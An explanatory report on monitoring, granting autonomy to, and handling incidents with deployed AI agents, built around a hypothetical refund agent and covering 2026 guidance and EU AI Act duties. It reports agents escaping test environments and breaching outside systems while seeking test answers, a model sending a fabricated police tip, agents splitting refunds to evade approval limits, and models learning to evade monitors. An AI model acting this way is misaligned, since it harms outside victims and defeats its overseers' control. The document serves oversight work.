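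Neither group of people was a strong safeguard. At four rules each, the 140 rules came from 35 people, who faced 245 unrequested actions and let about 60% through. The 20-point difference implies that the group judging each action let through about 40%. Nobody's money was at stake, and the three designs differed in several ways, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. The shop can still learn from the rules people chose. Because "ask" only postpones a decision, the shop should choose "never" for refunds to a card other than the one used for the purchase, and have the payment service enforce it.

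### Approving every step or stepping in when needed

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so overseers fall back on quick habits. Overseers also do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the skill they need to recognise mistakes. As agents become more capable, their overseers become less prepared for failures. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. The paper adds that developers may train later models on people's responses, in which case careless approvals would reinforce the agents' mistakes.

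The position paper recommends keeping human oversight and supporting it with deliberate pauses at important points, training in the signs of fatigue, staff rotation, and practice that preserves people's own skills. It also criticizes governance frameworks, including the EU's legal requirements for human oversight, for giving little attention to whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them. Much of its evidence comes from older automation, chatbots and developers' own accounts rather than from measurements of people who have supervised agents for years.

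Anthropic gives a more hopeful account, based on how people use Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in. It argues against laws that would require approval of every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily improving safety.

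The figures support the claim that experienced users don't simply stop supervising, but they don't show that these users catch more mistakes. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks. The group with 750 sessions also leaves out people who gave up on the agent early.

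The study also shows that less intervention can accompany better results. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But across customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and only 67% for complex ones, where mistakes can be harder to spot. People may be less involved in complex tasks because long tasks have too many steps to approve one by one. The percentages come from classifications by an AI model, which tended to overestimate human involvement.

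Both sides agree that having a person click "approve" is not enough, but they disagree about whether people will keep the attention and skill to step in at the right moment. A developer has a good chance of doing so, because she follows a task she set herself and can run the code to see whether it works. The shop's employees see fragments of 1,000 strangers' cases and can't test a refund this way, so they depend on software to pick out the cases where they should step in.

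How well employees review requests also depends on practice. Each employee could decide 20 requests a week before seeing the agent's decision, which would keep up her skill and show the shop where she and the agent disagree. The shop could also plant forbidden refunds among the approval requests. If employees catch fewer than 80% of them, for example, the shop should send them fewer requests or shorten their shifts.

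### Autonomy granted on evidence

If approvals lose value as they multiply, the operator should concentrate them on work the agent has not yet shown it can do. Researchers, AI companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 endorsed this approach. An agent starts under close oversight, and the operator relaxes the approval requirements as evidence of its reliability accumulates. In the resulting principles, the participants called for operators to keep adjusting autonomy based on performance data, and acknowledged that governance has not caught up with how companies grant autonomy.

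Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, divide the progression into four stages. For the refund agent, these could be:

- Assisted agent: the agent recommends a decision, and an employee makes it.
- Collaborative agent: the agent gathers the evidence and plans the next steps with an employee, and they share the work.
- Supervised autonomy: the agent pays small refunds itself, and employees review its work and handle the escalated cases.
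- Governed autonomy: the agent handles most requests within limits that software enforces, and employees audit the records.

The three pillars are transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. Transparency means that people can see and reconstruct what the agent did, and accountability means that they can trace each decision to an agent or a person. Cheng and colleagues use trustworthiness in a narrower sense than ISO/IEC does, to mean controlled delegation backed by policies and human oversight. All three pillars stay in place at every stage, while direct human participation decreases.

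Under this framework, an agent should advance based on demonstrated reliability, alignment and operational safety, but the stages don't specify a failure rate or a number of tasks. The example, a customer-service email agent, illustrates the framework but doesn't test it. The operator therefore has to supply the numbers.

### A rule for the refund agent

Suppose the shop installs a new version of the agent and at first has an employee decide every request. Before letting the agent pay refunds of up to $100 without approval, the shop wants evidence that the agent's violation rate is below 0.5%. By the earlier calculation for clean samples, about 600 reviewed tasks without a violation are enough at 95% confidence, which takes six days at 100 reviews a day. The full rule, with invented limits, might look like this:

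| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence required | 600 random requests of the kind the permission will cover, each checked by an employee against the photograph and the policy, with no violations |
| What the agent may then do alone | Pay one refund of up to $100 per order, if the payment service's checks pass; send refusals that offer the customer a review by an employee |
| What still needs approval | Refunds above $100; a second refund on an order |
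| What software always blocks | Refunds to a different card; messages containing another customer's data |
| What withdraws the permission | One severe violation; more than ten rejected refund attempts in a day; an alarm from the change detector; a gap in the records |
| What restarts the count | A new model, a new tool that can change records or move money, or a higher refund limit |

The permission covers only the kind of work in the sample. To raise the limit to $200, the shop would have to review another 600 requests in that range while employees still made the decisions, and collecting them could take weeks.

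A rate just under 0.5% still allows almost five violations a day. The shop can accept that for small refunds because each costs at most $100 and the payment service stops many of the forbidden ones. It couldn't accept five disclosures of customers' addresses a day, so software has to block them no matter how well the agent has performed.

Good agents often fail this test. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.2% has only about a 30% chance (0.998⁶⁰⁰) of completing 600 tasks without a violation. The shop could instead allow one violation in about 950 tasks, which supports the same 0.5% limit and gives this agent a 44% chance of passing, but it has to choose the rule before it sees the results.

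Restarting the count after every violation would undermine the 600-task requirement, because an agent that breaks a rule in exactly 0.5% of tasks would still reach 600 clean tasks in a row after about 3,850 tasks on average. If the shop allows two attempts, it needs to require about 740 clean tasks in a row on either attempt to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

The count's reliability depends on how well employees review the tasks. If they caught only 13.6% of violations, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the violation rate could still be as high as 3.7%, or 37 violations a day, after 600 apparently clean tasks. Approvals that take 30 seconds therefore shouldn't count towards the 600. Proper reviews, at five minutes each, would take one employee 50 hours, or six long days. That is worthwhile if it replaces 33 hours of hurried approvals every day.

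A new model restarts the count of clean tasks, because those tasks are evidence only about the version that handled them. While the old version keeps handling requests, the new one can make decisions on copies of them without acting, and employees can review those decisions. This can't fully replace a period of approvals, because no customer replies to the new version's questions. If the only change is a spelling correction in the instructions, rerunning the 200 baseline requests may be enough.

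The shop should withdraw the permission much faster than it grants it. After a false alarm, employees have to approve about 600 refunds that day, which takes five hours at 30 seconds each, but if the shop ignores a real alarm, the agent may spend the day paying refunds to people using a trick from a forum. If employees find that the agent was not at fault, for example because a carrier had sent wrong dates, the shop can restore the permission without a new count. If the shop changes the agent to fix the problem, the new version needs new evidence.

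### Single trust scores

A method that looks simpler is to combine all the signals into one trust score and give the agent full autonomy whenever the score is above 90, for example. Combining signals can reveal a problem sooner. Suppose, using invented figures, that the refund agent is degraded on 2% of days. More than five refunds are rejected on 40% of degraded days and 2% of normal ones, and an unusual number of refusals are overturned on 30% of degraded days and 5% of normal ones. The probability that the agent is degraded is 29% after the first signal alone and 71% after both.

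The calculation assumes that the signals are independent once we know the agent's state. If a rush of gift returns causes both signals, the second adds little information, and 71% is far too high.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, develop a much more elaborate model of this kind. They start from expected harm and divide it among three sources:

risk = sum over outcomes of (probability × harm) ≈ data risk + hardware risk + model risk

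This risk can't be observed directly, so CENTRY infers it from the AI system's interactions with its surroundings. It keeps a slowly changing estimate for each of the three sources of risk, and a fast-changing one that tracks ordinary behaviour. This should help it distinguish temporary changes from a lasting decline. CENTRY predicts the next interaction, measures how much the actual one differs, infers which hidden risks could explain the difference, and updates its model. It can then restrict the data, hardware or AI model that seems responsible.

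Finding the responsible part is the difficult step. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone doesn't uniquely determine how the risk divides among the data, the hardware and the model. If forbidden refunds increase, the new model may be misreading delivery dates, or the carrier may be supplying wrong ones. The basic version of CENTRY also has no separate component for tools. If the payment service started to read amounts in dollars instead of cents, CENTRY would have to attribute the resulting risk to one of the three existing components unless the shop had added a fourth.

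Under stated assumptions, Banerjee and Raju prove several guarantees, including limits on false alarms. They also give one illustrative example. Neither the proofs nor the example establishes that the estimate rises before a real deployed agent fails.

Simple averages can also hide a fall in one score behind gains in others. Suppose the shop averages the refund agent's scores for correct decisions, customer satisfaction and speed, and an update makes the agent more generous. Correct decisions fall from 94 to 88, but satisfaction rises from 80 to 90 and speed from 85 to 90. The average rises from 86 to 89 even though the number of wrong decisions doubles. Different weights would fix this example, but the shop still couldn't tell from the total which permission to restrict. An agent that pays too many wrong refunds needs a lower refund limit, whereas one that opens strangers' orders needs narrower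 access to the order system.

As with CENTRY, nobody has shown that Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score predicts which deployed agents will fail later. The shop could test a trust score by recording it every four weeks and counting the violations that reviewers find in the next four. The score adds useful information only if it predicts those violations better than the previous period's violation rate does. One year provides only 13 such periods, so a convincing test would need data from many agents. In the meantime, the shop can use the score to choose which extra traces employees read first, since a misleading score would waste only a few minutes.

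## Handling and reporting incidents

When an alarm turns out to be real, the shop has to limit the damage, find out what happened and decide when the agent may resume work. For ordinary computer incidents, it could follow NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues). NIST plans to update that guidance for AI. According to MeriTalk, NIST warned in its report on the May 2026 workshop that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. The usual order of steps still makes sense for an agent, but most of them are harder.

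### From the alarm to the restart

The employee should confirm the alarm from the original trace and the payment ledger. Engineers normally confirm a software fault by repeating whatever caused it, but a clean repeat is weak evidence that an agent made no mistake. If the refund agent makes a certain mistake one time in ten, five repeats will all look fine 59% of the time (0.9⁵). According to National Law Review, the US guidance of October 2026 recommends having people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with models from outside the agent's own model family.

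Somebody then has to stop or restrict the agent, usually before anyone knows the cause. Brennen (2026) notes in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that finding the cause can take weeks, and wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan for this period before it is deployed. Responders to an ordinary incident often isolate the affected machine, but an agent acts through several connected services, so this may not stop it. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop discussed this problem, and that containment based on an agent's permissions needs more attention.

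Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns of the opposite mistake, suspending a whole system unnecessarily because the operator can't tell how far an incident extends. Switching off the refund agent would leave 1,000 customers a day waiting, whereas blocking only its refund tool would let it keep answering questions. The containment plan should list who may impose each restriction. The first restriction should be automatic, because an agent can fail faster than people can react.

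An agent's access tokens can remain valid after its program is stopped, according to TechRadar, which also recommends searching for anything the agent left behind, including notes for other agents. A false "trusted buyer" note on an order could mislead the refund agent again after a restart. Only an outside AI provider can cancel the keys it issues, and the account holder may not know that one has leaked. In October 2026 the hosted service OpenCode told some users that their keys for outside AI providers had leaked. Lebanon24 reports that the leak affected 1.4% of users, some of whom described unauthorized charges of up to $1,700 in one night. The shop should list every credential its agent can use and who can revoke it.

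The shop needs to preserve the evidence before anyone repairs the agent. Logs and a copy of the machine may be enough for ordinary software, but an agent's behaviour also depends on a model that the vendor may withdraw. The shop should therefore immediately ask the vendor to keep that version and its logs. It should also check that its analysis tools will work. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, tried to analyse an attack in July 2026, the safety filters of commercial models blocked the work, according to The Record. Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks* reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own systems.

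A conventional bug usually affects everyone who takes the same path through the program, so a database query can find the people affected. An agent may handle one customer's complaint correctly and mishandle an identical complaint from the next, so employees have to read traces and check other agents that share the model. They should also state the limits of their search. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the logs under review doesn't prove that no data left the system.

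People affected by an incident need a notice before the investigation ends, even though the account may change. In its first notice, on 16 July, Hugging Face reported access to some internal datasets and credentials and said it was still assessing the effect on customers. It added a detailed timeline in its reconstruction of 27 July. Dubach considers the first notice appropriately cautious for what the company knew then. An agent's operator may also have to notify the model vendor and the owners of connected services, and the law may set deadlines.

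Changing an agent's instructions is less predictable than changing a line of code, because a new sentence can alter decisions on unrelated requests. A limit in the payment service is easier to test. After an incident in training, the October guidance calls for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the unwanted behaviour nor makes it harder to detect in future. Penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it, for example, might teach it to evade the monitor.

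Before restarting the agent, the operator should replay the recorded actions to check that the new controls would stop them. This test is more informative than giving the repaired agent the same message once, because the agent might behave correctly by chance. The operator should also test the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanism, and record who accepted the remaining risk.

### A wrong-refund episode

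Suppose that at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, the vendor changes the refund agent's model without notice. When one item in a larger order arrives broken, the new model often refunds the whole order. The payment service lets these refunds through because the date and card are right and the amount is no more than the customer paid. At 10 a.m. on Thursday, a detector that counts whole-order refunds raises an alarm. The response might go like this (the figures are invented).

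| Step | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Confirm | An employee compares ten whole-order refunds with the customers' photographs. In four cases, only one item was broken. |
| Restrict | At 10:40, the head of customer service requires an employee's approval for refunds on orders with several items. The agent continues to handle the rest. |
| Revoke | Nobody knows yet whether an attacker is involved, so an engineer replaces the agent's payment key. |
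| Preserve | The engineer copies all traces since Tuesday morning and asks the vendor to keep both model versions and their logs. |
| Find who was affected | Employees read all 93 whole-order refunds since the change and find 37 overpayments, totalling $1,665. They also read 200 refusals, find three wrong ones, and decide to read the remaining 340. |
| Notify | The shop tells the vendor and its own accountants. It pays the customers it wrongly refused, and lets the others keep the extra money. |
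| Correct | The vendor restores the old model. The payment service now holds whole-order refunds on orders with several items until an employee approves them. |
| Retest and resume | The engineer replays the 37 payment requests in a test copy, which holds them all. The agent passes the 200 baseline requests, and the head of customer service approves the restart. |

The refusals matter because a model that has become careless about broken items may have changed in other ways too. If the employees had looked only at what triggered the alarm, they would have restored the shop's position but overlooked the customers who had lost money.

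Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, slides for NIST's May workshop, propose dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems and harms caused by an AI system's use, development or malfunction. The overpayments would belong to the second category because this episode had no attacker. However, the guidance they propose for that category concentrates on national security and public safety, so the shop would still need its own procedure for wrong refunds.

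### Control incidents, near-misses and uninstructed actions

The October guidance covers a narrower group of events. A control incident is a significant uninstructed action by one or more agents that compromises the operator's rules or safeguards. According to National Law Review, those safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but posed an imminent or reasonably foreseeable danger of one.

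"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. These invented cases show how the terms might apply:

| Event | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Without being told to, the agent splits a large refund into smaller ones and gets past the approval limit | Control incident, if the action is significant |
| The agent attempts the same thing, but the payment service blocks it | Control near-miss, if it created a foreseeable risk of an incident |
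| Hidden text on a receipt directs the agent to split the refund | Cybersecurity incident |
| An employee tells the agent to split the refund | Neither kind of control event, because the operator's employee instructed it |
| The agent misreads one delivery date | Ordinary malfunction, probably not significant enough for a control incident |

The definition excludes prompt injection, in which the agent follows an attacker's instruction, because the agencies wanted to identify cases in which the agent itself departed from its task. One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's system without being told to.

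An expert at BeyondTrust, whose analysis Lebanon24 summarizes, objects that this distinction is hard to apply during an incident, when investigators often don't know why the agent acted. They start with an account, its permissions and a log of its actions. The shop should therefore contain the agent first and classify the incident after reading the trace.

### The ten October practices

NSA lists the guidance under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, with the date 16 October 2026. NIST, NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it together. National Law Review describes ten voluntary practices in five phases:

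| Phase | Practice | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place | Limit access, route network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build ways to stop agents quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Prepare the organization and its staff | Assess risks, score severity, hold drills and use independent auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Define each agent's boundaries and monitor its model, harness, host and network |
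| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and test the monitors with simulated attacks |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | Preserve models, environments, rejected actions and time-stamped logs |
| Respond | 6. Stop undesired activity | Shut down affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before resuming | Rebuild from verified versions, test the controls and document the remaining risk |
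| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal duties, then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Share information where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The agencies focus particularly on unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, and they tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it, which matters if the monitor is itself an AI model.

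A shop could use some of these measures too. A "canary" is something an agent should have no reason to touch, so any contact with it signals a problem. The shop could create a fictitious customer order and raise an alarm if the refund agent opens it. The Vanguard USA reports that the guidance also warns against using AI systems to test controls where they could harm critical systems by acting out of scope. The shop should run such tests on a copy of its payment service that can't move money.

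### What the 2026 incidents show about monitoring

The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026 took place during training or evaluation. In the best-documented one, OpenAI had disabled safeguards to measure its models' abilities, as Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor’s Test Just Broke Containment* (2026) explains. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how often deployed products fail. By contrast, the leak at OpenCode and the database deletion by Replit's coding agent in 2025 involved products already in use.

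In July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before it knew that an AI company's agents were responsible. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and disclosed its role the next day.

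OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach, CyberScoop (2026) reports. OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The unreleased model had previously escaped internal test environments without attacking outside systems. Such an escape could qualify as a control incident under the October definition, which doesn't require an outside victim.

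The two companies' evidence covered different parts of the incident. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 attack events, which helped establish what happened on its systems. OpenAI's investigation found that two models were involved and that an internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. It also identified other third parties whose publicly exposed credentials the agents had used. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

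TechRadar reports long delays in the other cases, but doesn't say who first noticed them or which records settled the facts:

- OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach of Services Australia's Medicare portal.
- An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and it went undetected for 72 days.
- Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May.
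- Meta also disclosed incidents, for which TechRadar gives no delays.

If they kept logs for only 90 days, Services Australia would have had six days left to examine them after OpenAI's notice, and the companies in Google's case would have had none. Organizations that have never used an agent may therefore need older access logs to investigate what someone else's agent did.

### The criticism about outside victims and identity logs

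The TechRadar author argues that the October guidance neglects such organizations. He is co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, so he has a commercial interest in how companies respond to these risks. He says that about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and that none of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also criticizes the guidance for leaving identity out of its list of layers to monitor.

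Practice 8 of the guidance calls on the organization running the agent to notify outside victims, even if they were not the agent's final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. But the guidance gives victims little direct help with their response. Practice 6.4, as TechRadar quotes it, covers revoking credentials "under the organization's control", so victims have to cancel any access the agent obtained in their own systems.

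BeyondTrust's expert, by contrast, calls identity the strongest part of the guidance, even though the word seldom appears. BeyondTrust sells identity security, so it also has a commercial interest in this assessment. The two views are compatible because the guidance covers limiting and revoking credentials but doesn't list identity logs as a separate monitoring layer. Organizations that deploy agents can also use separate guidance from CISA and its partners, which recommends strong identity management.

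### Why incident counts are not failure rates

TechRadar reports that the four companies disclosed roughly 30 incidents, but its author's own tally exceeds 80. Neither number gives a failure rate, because nobody has divided it by the number of comparable runs. Counts also depend on how hard companies search and how much they disclose. A company that examines old logs carefully may report more incidents than a less careful competitor whose agents fail more often.

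Collections of press reports have similar limits. Brennen describes an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. This is a good reason to prepare for accidents, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the share of an agent's failures that will be accidental, because journalists report only some incidents and these cases predate today's agents.

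Incident counts need careful interpretation even when the total number of runs is known. Lebanon24 reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. If the incidents were independent and the laboratory found them all, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 64,000 to one in 10,800. Undetected incidents would make the true rate higher. The rate also can't be applied to refund requests, which involve different tasks, tools and safeguards.

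Near-misses reveal weaknesses before anyone is harmed, but they too go unreported. The shop can calculate its rate of blocked refund attempts because it logs every rejection and knows how many requests the agent handled. It can't compare that rate fairly with another company's unless both count the same events and have similar customers and controls.

Published incidents are also good material for drills. Brennen's organization, In-Q-Tel, runs 60-minute role-playing exercises about AI failures. The shop could rehearse an alarm on a Saturday night and find out whether anyone on duty can suspend the agent's payment account.

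## Who is required to monitor, and who checks them

The refund agent's model, harness and tools may come from three different companies, and the shop may have built none of them. The law gives each company some duties, but the strictest apply only to agents that make certain kinds of decisions. For other agents, including this one, much of the division of work depends on contracts.

### Dividing the work

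The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, distinguishes between the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a finished AI system, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A shop that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, and its customers have no monitoring duties.

| Party | What it is best placed to notice | What it usually can't see |
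|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Changes in the model; misuse by many customers at once | The shop's refund policy and payments |
| Agent builder | Faults in how the model, instructions and tools work together | Complaints, and money that went to the wrong person |
| Supplier of a tool | Changes in its own software and data | What the agent does with the data |
| Deployer (the shop) | Wrong refunds, overturned refusals, careless approvals | Why the model's behaviour changed |
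| User (the customer) | A mistake in her own case | Everyone else's cases |

Suppose the parcel-tracking service starts putting the estimated delivery date in a field that used to hold the actual one. The model reads the field correctly. The builder's tests still pass because they use responses stored before the change, and the refusals look normal to the shop. Each company has looked after its own part, yet customers are losing refunds. Unless a contract gives the job to someone else, the shop has to compare the refusals with the carrier's records.

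*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that model developers can't fully anticipate the risks of a particular combination of harness, tools and surroundings. Those who build and deploy the agent know more about that combination but depend on the developer for information about the model. MeriTalk reported that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop wanted clear responsibilities across vendors.

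The Act partly closes this gap for high-risk systems. Article 25, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider and its suppliers of models, tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. An agent builder who relies on a volunteer's open-source connector therefore has no legal right to be warned before it changes. Because the rule covers only high-risk systems, the shop has to negotiate such terms for its refund agent itself. It needs access to the vendor's traces, advance notice of changes, and the name of someone who can stop each component.

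A company can't avoid being a deployer by leaving the technical work to others. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains European Commission guidelines under which a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control. The guidelines concern the Act's transparency rules, but the shop would struggle to argue that its agent's vendor is the deployer.

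Duties can also go unassigned within one company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a code for developers of the most capable models. The code separates risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and requires resources for the people responsible, including staff, money, information and computing power. If the shop adopted this scheme, the head of customer service would own the refund agent's risk, an analyst would monitor it, an internal auditor would check the analyst's work, and the board would oversee all three. This separation would keep the head of customer service from judging her own decisions.

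### Which agents count as high-risk

Most of the Act's monitoring duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. An agent can fall into this class in two ways, regardless of how often it fails. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, or the product itself, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Or its provider can intend it for a use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement.

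Suppose the shop has a second agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and rejects the weakest. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists employment and worker management among the Annex III areas, so this hiring agent is probably high-risk. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as one that does a narrow procedural task. A program that only converts CVs to a common format might be exempt. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which the hiring agent does when it uses personal data to predict how well someone will work.

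The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because deciding refunds for a shop is not an Annex III use. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make clear that systems that talk to people are AI, unless this is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives customer-service chatbots as an example, and reports fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The notice isn't necessary when an AI tool only helps an employee who sends the final answer. Consumer and data-protection law still apply, but nothing in the Act requires the shop to count the agent's violations.

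An agent can become high-risk without any change to its software. If the shop starts using the refund agent to score applicants for warehouse jobs, Article 25 makes the shop the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then give the shop documentation, information about known failures, and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the shop would still have a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

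General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers may not know how customers will use them. Draft Commission guidelines of 19 May 2026, described by Gardhouse and colleagues, treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the same materials show those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Under the draft, a vendor that advertises an agent for "any office task" would not avoid high-risk classification by banning hiring decisions in the small print.

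Gardhouse and colleagues also cite a March 2023 study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify almost 40% of 106 AI uses. The study came out more than a year before the Act's final text, so the share may be different now.

### What the high-risk rules require after release

The duties divide between the provider and the deployer. Here they are for the hiring agent, assuming the shop bought it from a vendor.

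| Article | Who must act | Duty | What it means for the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | The system must record events automatically; whoever controls the logs keeps them for at least six months | The vendor builds the logging, and both companies keep the logs they control |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | A recruiter can reverse a rejection and halt the agent |
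| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if it may present a serious risk | The shop trains a recruiter and gives her the authority to stop the agent |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and check that it still complies | The vendor gathers results from all the employers that use the agent |
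| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority | The vendor reports systematic discrimination |

Article 72 also covers interactions with other AI systems where relevant, which suits agents that work together. But a provider can't analyse results that deployers don't send. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant", so the contract should specify which results the shop sends and how often.

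Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days for the most widespread breaches and for disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that finds a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

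One misread CV is unlikely to qualify as a serious incident. If the agent systematically rejects qualified women, that probably does qualify, but no single trace would reveal it, so someone has to compare the outcomes for many applicants. The duty to report therefore has little effect unless the monitoring can find such a pattern.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it can be difficult to prove that an agent caused the harm when the model, tools and settings come from different companies. But under Article 73, a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to trigger a report.

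The Act lets providers decide what failure rate is acceptable. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" but gives no figures. A harmonised standard, an official technical standard that companies can follow to show compliance, could make this requirement more precise. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. Gardhouse and colleagues say the standard on accuracy will contain metrics and methods but no thresholds for release.

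The missing standards are one reason why the high-risk rules don't apply yet. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the notice that a customer is dealing with AI |
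| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Older guides may give outdated dates. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing in July 2026, still give August 2026 for the high-risk duties. Until December 2027, the shop can use its hiring agent in the EU without the monitoring that Articles 26 and 72 describe, though employment and equality law already apply.

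### General-purpose models and their regulators

The company that develops the underlying model has separate duties, whatever the agent is for. All providers of general-purpose models must give certain information about the model to those who build on it. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

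A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can do this. It requires them to test the model with tools and a harness, use outside evaluators, and monitor the model after release. They must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. The code isn't aimed at errors such as wrong refunds or misread delivery dates, so a developer could follow all of it and still release a model that makes them.

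Sources disagree about the legal benefit of signing the code. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following it creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the company complies unless someone shows otherwise. European Parliament Research says that only harmonised standards create this presumption, which is the better reading of Article 55. A company can still use the code to help demonstrate compliance.

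The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities generally supervise high-risk systems, a split that is awkward for agents. If one company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office supervises the agent too. If the hiring agent combines one company's model with another's harness, a national authority has to investigate the agent and the AI Office has to investigate the model, even though neither part alone may explain the discrimination.

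The authorities have strong powers, including unannounced inspections and, under certain conditions, access to source code, but it is less clear whether they have enough staff. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which promote AI rather than enforce rules. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. The Office's low technical salaries are also a problem, at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. A rejected applicant can complain to a national authority but can't sue under the Act itself, so enforcement depends largely on these authorities.

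### The United States and Singapore

Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no general law requiring deployers to monitor their agents and no standard mandatory channel for reporting failures. Federal policy relies mainly on voluntary work. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, promotes industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, but companies don't have to take part or adopt the results.

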